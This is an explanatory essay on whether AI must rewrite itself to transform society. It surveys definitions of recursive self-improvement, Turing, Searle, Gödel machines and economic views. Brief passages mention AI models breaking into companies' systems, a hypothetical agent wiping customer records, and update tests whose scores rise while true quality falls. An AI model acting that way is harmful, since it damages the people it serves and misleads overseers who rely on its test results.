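# Whether AI must be able to improve itself before it can transform the world

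## The argument and the terms it depends on

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase in the 2000s. For decades it concerned machines that nobody could build. Conitzer (2026) observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the best systems can now program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently for long periods, and that AI companies are starting to pursue RSI.

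Whether AI must be able to improve itself before it can transform the world is a separate question. People who think it must often reason that AI is only a software tool, confined to a virtual domain, and cannot change society unless it learns to rewrite its own algorithms and architecture. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out. In AI, the word covers the procedures for both training and running a model. The architecture is the fixed layout of a neural network, which determines how its parts connect.

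Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An AI system is software that runs on ordinary computers.
2. Software acts only in a virtual domain, and only as its makers arranged.
3. Transforming a society takes more than that.
4. Only a system that changes its own algorithms and architecture could supply what is missing.

Therefore AI cannot transform a society until it can change its own algorithms and architecture.

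Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second combines two claims, and either can be true without the other. A lift's control program acts outside the virtual domain because it moves a cabin full of people, but it does only what its makers arranged. A chess program plays moves that its programmers did not foresee and could not have found, even though it acts only within the game.

This is a problem for the fourth premise. If the objection is that software cannot act physically, rewriting the software will not change that. A defender can reply that a program that had rewritten itself many times would be clever enough to get people or machines to act for it. That may be true, but a model that people had trained to the same level could do the same. The fourth premise therefore depends on the uncertain empirical claim that people cannot build AI of the required ability unless the AI takes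 over the job of improving itself.

### Necessary or sufficient

The argument concludes that self-modification is necessary for AI to transform the world. Self-modification means a system's changing its own code, architecture or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that determine what the model does). This conclusion neither implies nor follows from the claim that self-modification is sufficient, meaning that the transformation will follow once AI can modify itself. An engineer might accept necessity but not sufficiency because she thinks that only self-improving AI will ever be good enough to remake the economy, but expects building permits and clinical trials to delay it for years. An economist might accept only sufficiency, expecting self-improving AI to overturn everything but thinking that today's models would get there too, more slowly, once every office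 had learned to use them.

Anthropic rejects both claims in *When AI builds itself*. It would expect major changes in the world even if AI's capabilities froze at today's level, which it thinks unlikely, because the models have only begun to spread through the economy. It also warns that achieving RSI would not by itself immediately change how factories produce, societies organise or markets work. For example, finding out what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the AI. Because Anthropic sells AI, it has an obvious interest in the forecast about today's models, but it has less interest in the warning, which plays down the most dramatic thing it might build.

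*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI systems against research benchmarks, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy values. AI could quickly get better at making AI more efficient while hardly improving at anything a hospital or a builder needs, which is another reason to doubt that self-improvement is enough to transform the world.

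Different evidence would refute each claim. If models that never modified themselves transformed the world, self-improvement would not be necessary for transformation, though it might still be sufficient. A self-improving system that left the economy largely unchanged would show only that self-improvement is not sufficient.

### How a model is trained, fixed and used

A language model begins as an architecture filled with random weights. A training program gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or part of a word with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training program adjusts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely. The developers then stop training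 and copy the weights onto the computers that will serve users.

A language model in use is normally a fixed model, meaning that its weights and architecture do not change. Each pass through the model uses the same weights and produces one more piece of text, which is added to the input for the next pass. The weights therefore store nothing from the conversation.

A model with fixed weights can still vary a great deal in its behaviour, because an ordinary program around it, called the scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. For example, a model that saves notes to a file on Monday will act differently after reading them on Tuesday, even though its weights are the same.

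So "changing itself" could refer to a change in any of six things:

- The scaffold is the easiest to alter. Users and companies rewrite it all the time, and since it is ordinary code a model can rewrite it too. In the terms of *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), such a change alters the software through which fixed weights act.
- The weights change when someone trains the model further. Engineers usually do this, though an AI system can manage the work: Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes one, A-Evolve-Training, that modestly improved a language model of 30 billion weights over four rounds of experiments.
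- People and AI now write the training code together. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of all the code that the company adopted as of May 2026, but people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, as Der Spiegel (2026) reported of the field in general.
- AI can also propose changes to the architecture. ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, invents and tests new architectures, training data and learning algorithms. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, its builders supply the purpose of each experiment and the core ideas.
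- A successor model is a new model with new weights. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, know of no disclosed system that designs its own successor or sets its own research agenda, as Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, report.
- Chips set how much computing power, or compute, is available to train models, run them and test ideas. Engineers design them with growing help from AI. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a paper whose title announces an AI chip that AI designed, verified and deployed in two weeks.

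How independent AI is depends heavily on which of these is involved. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by the team that built an open model for mathematics and search, grades AI's independence in each part of that team's work, from level 1 (help with single steps) to level 5 (full autonomy). AI reached level 4 in running experiments and deploying the model, which means it planned and carried out the work within aims that people set. It was least independent in designing the architecture and the learning algorithm, the two tasks that premise 4 names, where it was mostly at level 2 and never rose above 3. This gives some reason to doubt that self-rewriting AI will come soon. One team's grading of itself is thin evidence, but it fits what Der Spiegel and New Atlas report.

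A model being fixed is less of a problem for recursive self-improvement (RSI), because a fixed model that writes the training code for its successor has improved AI without modifying itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself, and attributes the improvement to a whole research system of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to mean that AI's output feeds back into the making of AI. Premise 4 is therefore narrower than it looks, and showing that no AI will ever edit its own weights would not count against RSI.

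### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) very broadly. It includes cases in which people still do almost all the work and cases in which AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system, and the gains may explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or quickly fizzle out. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. RSI has not begun under Anthropic's definition, but under Ord's it has been going on for a decade, because AI found better procedures for training neural networks in 2016 and a faster way of multiplying matrices in 2022.

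Older definitions focus less on who does the improving than on what improves. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky used recursive self-improvement to mean improvement in a system's capacity to improve, not just in its performance at tasks. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) similarly distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Programs of the first two kinds are already common, but only the third kind could replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so repeatedly. Of all the definitions, this last one comes closest to what premise 4 requires.

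Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, divide a system into a learner, which acts, and an improver, which changes the learner. A robot that grasps better after a hundred failures has a better learner. If it also notices that its practice never includes slippery objects, revises its practice schedule and keeps the new schedule for later training, its improver has changed too. They use the term recursion only when the improver changes in this way. Whether the new schedule is better is a separate question, and answering it requires starting two identical learners with the same budget, training one under the old improver and one under the new, and comparing them on independent tests.

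By that standard, many current uses of the term are loose. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a coding model repeatedly repaired packages of robot-control code, and three finished packages then succeeded in 148 of 150 trials with no model running. This is useful engineering, but it is far from an AI redesigning its own mind, because the repairs improved the packages without changing the model.

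Cunningham and colleagues find the term so muddled that they break it into separate ones.

| Term | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's output today becomes its input tomorrow | Almost every technology has such loops, and AI has had them for a long time |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Companies may go on employing people, because of regulation or slow adoption |
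| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing | The acceleration may later run out |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | How far reality would follow the mathematics before something broke |

Most other writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The looser sense is more useful here. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

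The most important distinction is between automating research and accelerating it. Suppose AI does all AI research, and progress is measured by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Suppose also that each doubling of efficiency makes the next year's gain one and a half times as large. The gains grow, but the level they build on has doubled, so the percentage growth rate falls to three quarters of what it was. An AI company could therefore meet Anthropic's strict definition in full and still see its percentage growth slow. Acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles the gains that follow, which automation does not guarantee.

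A Chinese paper of September 2026, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, grades AI by how much of the improvement process it controls. Its authors come from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among others. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) both outline the scale, which comes to this:

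1. AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
2. AI chooses how to improve.
3. AI determines what new information or experience it needs.
4. AI goes on adapting after its release.
5. AI refines the methods of improvement themselves, and later systems inherit the refined methods.

A chatbot that corrects one of its answers does not count as genuine RSI on this scale, since the paper requires gains that outlast a single task and pass to successors. The paper predicts that software engineering will move up the scale more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, but gives no dates. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that because the paper describes a gradual handover, there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. Peter Bentley of University College London set a stricter requirement than Anthropic's, telling the same outlet that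 the whole idea was nonsense unless a system could also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings.

The scale measures control but not speed. A level 5 system could refine its methods for years with little effect, while good engineers quickly improved a level 1 system. A claim about RSI therefore means little unless its author says whether AI does part or all of the work, and whether this is supposed to accelerate progress.

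### Two yardsticks and four views

"Transform the world" also needs a definition. A transformation is a change in output, work or security across a whole society, whereas a breakthrough is a result that experts had sought and failed to get. History gives little reason to treat one as a sign of the other, though people often do. In 1976, two mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which settled a question more than a century old but did not change daily life. The shipping container changed where the world makes its goods, but inventing it did not require solving a problem that had defeated experts.

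Anthropic's own best example shows how these measures apply. In a few weeks, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Whether that transforms security depends on how many of the flaws people fix, and the company concedes that fixing them is now the slow part.

Four views compete over the argument:

- A program on an ordinary computer can only be a tool, so whatever changes society will come from the people who use it.
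- AI can transform society without rewriting itself, because fixed models in good scaffolds, spread widely enough, can already do the work that matters.
- Self-improvement could set off an intelligence explosion, because each generation of AI would speed up the making of the next.
- Self-improvement will run into limits, because ideas get harder to find and because compute, data and real-world experiments do not speed up just because the software does.

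Only the first of these supports the original argument, and it does so only partly, because a strict believer in it would say that a self-rewriting program is also a tool. The others are partly compatible, since someone can think that fixed models are enough to transform a society and still expect, or fear, an intelligence explosion.

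## The view that a program on an ordinary computer can only be a tool

The idea that a computer can only be a tool is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken instructions from punched cards, but he never finished building it. Ada Lovelace published long notes on the design in 1843 (reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology). She warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

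The best case for the tool view still starts from that remark. A program's output follows from its instructions and its input. People supply both, so anything in the output that looks like initiative came from a person, however long the calculation. A faster computer carries out more instructions per second but still originates nothing. If this is right, AI affects society only through people's use of it.

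Lovelace thought that such a machine could be very important, so her view does not support the claim that a mere tool cannot change the world. She worked out how the engine would compute the Bernoulli numbers, an endless series that turns up in many parts of mathematics, and found that the same twenty-five operation cards would produce as many of them as anyone wanted. She also pointed to about 295 published figures for irregularities in the moon's motion, of which only 101 agreed exactly between astronomers' calculations. The engine would remove the most common source of such errors. She thought its value in reaching results that nobody could work out by hand might be almost incalculable.

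### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, answered several versions of Ada Lovelace's objection a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). One version was that a machine never does anything new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. Another was that machines never surprise us, and he replied that they often surprised him. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict how it would answer a new number.

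Surprise alone is weak evidence of originality, since a roulette wheel surprises people too. Turing expected his critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, and he answered that the same would be true if a person or a book had surprised him. His stronger argument was that the objection wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has come close to working out everything that follows from them. An answer can therefore follow strictly from a program's instructions even if nobody knew it beforehand.

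Turing's stronger reply concerns learning. He estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, even if they discarded none of their work. He proposed instead to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then teach it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. Lovelace's rule that a machine does what we know how to order it to do fails for a machine that learns, because people know only how to direct its teaching. Engineers build today's AI in roughly this way. They write the training program, but that program produces the weights, which nobody can read as they would read instructions.

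A defender can still point out that people wrote the training text, chose the goal of the training and built the computer. But students also learn from other people's books and work towards other people's exams, and we do not usually deny that students can be original.

Turing did not claim to have proved his case. He called some of his arguments "recitations tending to produce belief", including a comparison with an atomic pile. When a neutron enters a small pile from outside, it causes a disturbance that dies away, much as Lovelace's engine responds to an order and then stops. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds are like the small pile and produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few develop a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, a question no argument could settle in 1950.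 AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and the unqualified claim that machines originate nothing is now very hard to defend.

### The hammer and the hand

More recent defenders of the view rely more on agency than on originality. In *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI*, a paper for a 2024 conference on technology ethics, Schlienger holds that the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand. Schlienger argues that programming languages have grammar and meaning, as English does, and that a language gets its meaning from the people who use it. A running program therefore works through meanings that people put there, and its apparent thinking is human thinking at a distance. Schlienger worries most that talk of autonomous AI hides the people whose purposes the machine serves.

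This argument assumes that humans have written every line of software. That was true of most older programs, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, and no human wrote the weights of any language model. Schlienger considers the objection that the argument fits only simple if-then programs, and answers that human language also builds complex meanings out of simple oppositions. This reply addresses complexity, but not the fact that no human wrote the weights. If everyone who wrote the training text counts as an author of the weights, then an "extension of human cognition" is just something that learned from people, which is also true of every educated person.

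The comparison is also loose. A person aims each blow of a hammer, but an AI agent asked to find the fault in a program chooses which files to open, what to test and when to stop. A hired contractor would be a closer comparison. Even if the comparison with a tool fit perfectly, it would not support the original argument, because the plough was strictly a tool and it changed how most people lived.

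An essay from the Internet Governance Project instead bases the view on values, arguing that machines want nothing because they are not alive. People set their objectives and can switch them off. According to the essay, a machine could act against its program only if it had physical autonomy, self-programming, a survival instinct and the ability to reproduce. Of the arguments for the tool view, this one comes closest to the premise that AI must rewrite itself, but self-programming is only one of its four requirements. By the essay's reasoning, a program that rewrote itself but lacked the other three would still be a tool.

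The same essay describes armed drones that attacked soldiers in Libya's civil war in 2020 without needing a data link to an operator. It also compares a weapon that kills people by accident to a runaway train. The essay uses both examples to argue, fairly, that humans stay responsible. The examples also show that a machine with no values or purposes can have large effects that nobody chose at the time.

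### Virtual space and simulated storms

Xie (2025) also defends this view in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, dividing an automated system into a control centre that runs the algorithms, sensors that collect data, and actuators, such as motors, that carry out instructions. A language model is a small part of the control centre, so Xie concludes that its uses are in virtual space and that it cannot directly affect the real world.

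This is correct for a bare model, which produces only text. But a model can still affect the world indirectly, as an air traffic controller directs aircraft by talking to pilots over a radio. In Xie's own account of automated systems, an engineer can connect the control centre to actuators, or to people who follow its advice, and a model could be connected in the same way. Many important things can be done without an actuator, because bank balances and trade secrets are already stored on computers. AI models have broken into the systems of real companies.

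Xie calls AI essentially no different from the stone axes and bows of the Stone Age and denies that it can replace people, but also thinks that people could misuse it badly enough to destroy humanity. If so, AI could transform a society while remaining only a tool.

The philosopher John Searle gave a deeper version of the worry in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He saw no more reason to think that a computer simulation of understanding understands anything than to think that a simulation of a rainstorm will leave anyone wet. In his best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. Readers outside find the answers fluent, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules understands no more than the person does.

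The usual answer is that whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what is simulated. A computer model of a storm contains no wind or water, so it is not a storm. But a proof is a series of steps that each follow from earlier ones, so a computer that prints such a series has printed a real proof. The same is true of sums, chess moves, translations and working programs. A simulated drug is not a drug, because a patient needs real molecules, but a computer's recipe for a drug is a real recipe. Even a simulated storm is useful, since a forecast based on it can keep ships in harbour.

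Searle thought that understanding depends on the physical powers of brains, so a program that simulates it no more produces understanding than a simulated storm produces rain. Others think a program can produce real understanding, just as it can produce a real proof. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised an early form of this dispute in 1949, when he said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks either. He agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before asking what machines can do. The same seems true of asking how AI could change society, because if an AI system designs a drug that works, patients recover whether or not anything in the computer understood chemistry.

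The answer has a limit, though. Anyone can check a proof line by line, but most information is useful only if it is true of the world. A recommended dose is a real recommendation whether a doctor or a computer produces it, but somebody has to try it on patients to find out whether it is right.

### How fixed rules can run changeable ones

A defender of this view could give up these arguments and claim only that a fixed program is a tool, while a program that can change itself might be more. Computing theory provides a way to test whether self-modification adds anything, in principle, to what a program can do.

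Turing described a digital computer as having three parts: a store, an executive unit that carries out single operations, and a control that ensures the instructions are carried out in the right order. The store holds both the data and the instructions, with the instructions written as numbers. In his example, 6809430217 is the instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the one in position 4302, and the last two digits, 17, specify the operation. Because the instructions are numbers in the store, a program can overwrite them as easily as its data. Engineers call this design the stored program. Literal self-modification is therefore as old as the modern computer, and Turing listed programs that improve themselves among "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

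Such a computer is also universal, meaning it can imitate any other machine that works in distinct steps, given enough storage and a description of that machine. Turing concluded that, speed aside, one computer with the right program can do the work of all such machines. The same computer can therefore run a payroll and play chess.

Turing saw that learning seemed paradoxical for a machine of this sort, because its rules are supposed to say how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should never change. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid temporarily, and he pointed to the Constitution of the United States, which can stay the same while Congress passes and repeals laws. In an example from earlier in his article, a mother wants her son Tommy to ask at the cobbler's each morning whether her shoes are ready. Instead of reminding him every day, she puts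 up a notice in the hall that tells him to go there, and to destroy the notice once he has brought the shoes home. Tommy's behaviour changes with the notices in the hall, but his habit of obeying them stays the same.

A program that works like Tommy is an interpreter. Its code only fetches a rule from memory, carries it out and goes on to the next. If a rule is an instruction to replace another rule, the interpreter replaces it and behaves differently from then on, although its own code has not changed.

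A fixed interpreter can hold any self-rewriting program in memory as data and carry out its steps one by one, including the steps that alter the program, and it will arrive at the same answers. Self-modification therefore adds nothing to what a computer can compute, given enough time and storage.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a general version of this. Lu considers tasks that ask a yes-or-no question about every whole number. The sources of information available to a system determine which of these tasks it can solve. A new outside source of answers can enlarge that set, but the system cannot enlarge it by revising its solver, its tests or even the part that does the revising. For example, no program can tell for every possible program whether that program will ever stop, even after rewriting itself a million times. Lu notes that this does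 not limit practical improvement, because the theory ignores running time and memory.

### An example with a thousand names

Suppose an interpreter has an alphabetical list of 1,000 names and a rule in memory for finding one of them: start at the top and compare each name with the target until they match. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, this takes about 500 comparisons on average.

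The interpreter then stores a different rule. Under this rule, it looks at the middle name and discards the later half of the list if the wanted name comes earlier in the alphabet, or the earlier half if it comes later. It then repeats this with the names that remain. At most 500 names are left after the first look, 250 after the second and one after the ninth, so the search never takes more than ten looks. The advantage grows with the length of the list. For a million names, the old rule needs about 500,000 looks on average, while the new one needs at most 20.

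Both rules find the same names, but the halving rule is faster, and the interpreter gained that speed without any change to its own code. A program that overwrote its own code with the halving rule would also need up to ten looks. It could save a little more time because it wouldn't have to read each rule as an interpreter does, but that would cut the time by roughly the same proportion however long the list is.

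A supporter of the original argument can reply that speed matters. Nobody will ever finish a search that takes a billion years, so a faster method can make possible what was impossible in practice. This is a good point, and theory therefore refutes only the "in principle" version of the claim. But the halving rule works equally well whether the interpreter discovered it or a programmer typed it in. The argument then depends on the empirical claim behind premise 4, that people could not find the improvements that matter, and no theorem about computers bears on that claim.

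### Learning within one conversation

A language model with fixed weights behaves somewhat like an interpreter whose rules are stored as text. Suppose a user tells it that in an invented language *tam* means "house", *tamiko* means "houses", *rel* means "river" and *reliko* means "rivers", then asks for the plural of *bos*, which means "tree". The model can answer *bosiko* without any change to its weights, even though the language is new to it.

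Roughly, the model turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then compares the numbers for the current piece with those for earlier pieces and mixes in information from the pieces that match best, a step called attention. The weights determine what counts as a match and what happens to the information. Training adjusted those weights on huge amounts of text in which patterns near the beginning help to predict what comes later, so the model acquired general procedures for picking up a pattern and continuing it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a simple procedure of this kind, in which some parts of a model find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it then.

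A fixed model can pick up the rules of a new game, a company's house style or a better method for a task from text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. But the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the millions of examples that some skills require will not fit. It may also misapply a rule that a software interpreter would follow exactly. And it loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, unless the scaffold saves notes.

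Depth is also limited, because a single pass through the model goes through a fixed number of layers and can carry out only so many steps in succession. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) that models partly get round this by writing out intermediate steps, since each pass can read what earlier passes wrote. An outside memory helps more. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that a Google language model with unchanged weights could run a universal machine once an ordinary program gave it a memory to read from and write to. This method is far too slow to be practical, but it shows that fixed weights are no barrier in principle to universal computation.

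### Rewriting only after a proof

If self-modification can make a program faster, a program that reliably found its own speed-ups would still be useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the purest version on paper in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems rely on a formula that refers to itself.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, known facts about its environment, the resources each computation uses and the measure of success it should maximise. The searcher goes through possible proofs until it proves that switching to a certain new program now will bring more success than leaving the code as it is. The machine then switches to the new program, which can replace everything, including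 the proof searcher.

The proof has to show that switching now is better than leaving the code as it is, even though a machine that keeps its code will go on searching and may find something better later. Schmidhuber can therefore prove that each switch is the best one available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources, and not just an improvement on the current program. His design can also speed up its own searcher, whereas earlier designs had a fixed searcher and could never remove the delays it caused.

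The proofs are hard to get. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass up some real improvements. One with limited power must also pass up improvements whose proofs take too long to find. An even more basic problem in practice is that a proof applies to the world only as the axioms describe it, and nobody has written down axioms for a hospital or a stock market.

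Most learning systems offer only noisy measurements of whether a change helped. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system searches for changes and confirms them in separate steps, and it adopts a change only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of error across the whole series of changes within a set limit. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, and the system has to balance accepting bad changes, missing good ones and the amount of testing needed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a working program that rewrites its own code, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

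*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checker, however clever, can always reach a verdict, accept every real improvement and accept nothing else. Suppose that the old program prints 0 and that any program that prints 1 is an improvement. A candidate program can run the checker on itself, then print 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it. A checker that always reaches a verdict must therefore either accept a program that is no better than the old one or reject an improvement. A checker that makes random choices and errs no more than a third of the time cannot exist either.

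The proof uses a contrived candidate, so the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary updates are impossible to check. A Gödel machine avoids the problem by giving up one of the three demands. It accepts only updates it can prove are improvements, so it misses improvements it can't prove. Developers usually avoid the problem by testing a limited number of candidates for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that this restores the guarantees, but only for the score on the limited test. They construct a series of updates in which that score rises at every step while the true quality falls.

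An example from Lu shows how tests can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. Write numbers in binary, so that 1 is 001, 3 is 011, 5 is 101 and 6 is 110. Under one rule, the answer is yes if exactly one of the last two digits is a 1. Under another, the answer is yes if the third digit from the end is a 1. Both rules give no for 3 and yes for 5 and 6, but they disagree about 1. A learner could therefore pass all three tests with either rule, and the tests would not show which was correct. Testing 1 instead of 6 would have shown this, but the learner can rely on that only because Lu specifies in advance what form the rule can take.

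Human engineers face these difficulties just as much. Schmidhuber remarks that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. The theorems limit how well anyone can verify an improvement, whoever proposes it, so they are no reason to treat AI that people improved as a tool and AI that improved itself as something else.

### Whether compounding improvement requires introspection

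Another argument is that self-improvement is harder than it looks, because machines make things simpler than themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann noticed this in the late 1940s, and noticed that living things have offspring at least as complex as their parents. He thought machines above a critical size could do the same, and he designed on paper a self-reproducing machine that contained a full description of itself.

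Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold. They propose that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it has a working model of itself. It must be able to predict what it will do, compare the prediction with what happens, and change itself accordingly. They prove part of this for an idealised case, showing that a self-contained program that can deliberately change any part of itself must contain a description of itself and a means of reading it. They acknowledge that applying the idea to real language models is still a conjecture.

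They find only what they call "quasi-introspection" in current models, and the evidence they review is mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour, which suggests the first had some inside knowledge of itself. A study of 21 models found no such advantage. Models can judge fairly well which questions they can answer, but there is no evidence that a deployed model can inspect or control its own weights. The weights are also far too numerous to fit into the text a model can take in.

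If the conjecture is true, it is an obstacle for a model that tries to improve alone, but much less of one for an AI company, where a model can write the training code for a successor and people or programs can then measure whether the successor is better. Farmers similarly bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. The conjecture may well matter for how soon people could leave the process altogether, but it does not show that AI needs introspection to get better or to change a society.

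### Ordinary and brain-like hardware

The original argument starts from the fact that AI runs on ordinary computers, as if different hardware might make it more than a tool. The obvious candidates are neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, so running a neural network means constantly moving weights from memory to the processor, which can use more energy than the arithmetic does. Neuromorphic chips keep the weights next to the circuits that use them. In many designs, a circuit also sends a brief pulse only when it has a signal to pass on, and uses little power the rest of the time.

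The possible energy savings are large. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip in an AI data centre can draw 700 watts or more. Cheaper and faster computation could let robots, hearing aids and farm machinery run capable models without a data centre, so better hardware might well affect how much AI changes society. But the leading models still run on conventional chips, which have also been getting more efficient.

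None of this would change what a computer can compute. Turing noted that Babbage's engine was to be entirely mechanical, and concluded that since all digital computers are equivalent apart from speed and storage, the use of electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance". The same reasoning applies to the use of pulses.

Even if brains and some brain-like chips work with continuous quantities instead of digits, a digital computer can represent those quantities to as many decimal places as matter. Real continuous devices are noisy, so their values mean nothing beyond some decimal place. Turing considered one such device, the differential analyser, which solved equations with smoothly varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict its exact answers, but it could give answers of the right sort. Asked for pi, for instance, it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with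 suitable probabilities. Theorists have described imaginary machines that store infinitely precise numbers and can compute more than any digital computer, but nobody knows how to build one.

The claim about hardware also fits badly with the rest of the original argument. If running on an ordinary chip did limit an AI to being a tool, self-modification would not remove that limit, because a program that has rewritten all its code still runs on the same chip.

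### What survives of the tool view

The part of this view that holds up is mostly about human responsibility. Computer scientists call a system autonomous if it runs without needing a prompt at every step, according to an article on AIhub. Moral philosophers who follow Kant reserve the word for a being that can act on principles it has reflected on and endorsed, which no current AI system can do, according to the article. People who blame a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draw attention away from those who trained it, set its permissions and decided to use it. Schlienger shares this worry, which is sound however capable AI becomes. If a company's agent wipes a customer's records, the company should answer for it, whether or not the agent had rewritten its own code beforehand.

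AI also depends on people in a more practical way. Rani and Williams (2026), both of the International Labour Organization, stress in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* that AI relies on vast amounts of human labour throughout its life. People also build the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centres. This gives them some control, since those who keep a system running can usually stop it. But it does not limit how much the system can change. Railways changed where people lived and what they ate, even though they needed drivers, signalmen and track workers every day. Someone who holds the tool view can therefore accept that AI may transform society, provided that people get the credit and the blame.

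## The view that AI can transform society without rewriting itself

Steam engines and electric motors transformed societies even though people did all the redesigning. In the 1760s James Watt saw that existing steam engines wasted much of their steam by heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke, so he added a separate chamber where the steam could condense. Later engineers raised the pressure and put engines on rails and in ships. A technology therefore does not have to modify itself to transform a society, and people who hold this view see no reason for AI to be an exception.

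Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that people use across the economy and that prompts further inventions. The IMF (2025) names electricity as the general-purpose technology of the second industrial revolution and information technology as that of the third. It also describes how such a change can hurt workers. Early in the industrial revolution, demand for weavers grew and their wages rose. Power looms, which could not alter themselves, later left many hand-loom weavers with collapsing wages and 18-hour days.

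The comparison with electricity can't show that AI is as useful, because that depends on what AI can do. It also can't show how long the change would take, and people who share this view disagree widely about that.

### Change over decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that it also counts as "normal". They argue that a new method, such as the language model, does little for the economy until somebody builds a product with it, people decide to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster progress in AI research directly speeds up only the invention of new methods.

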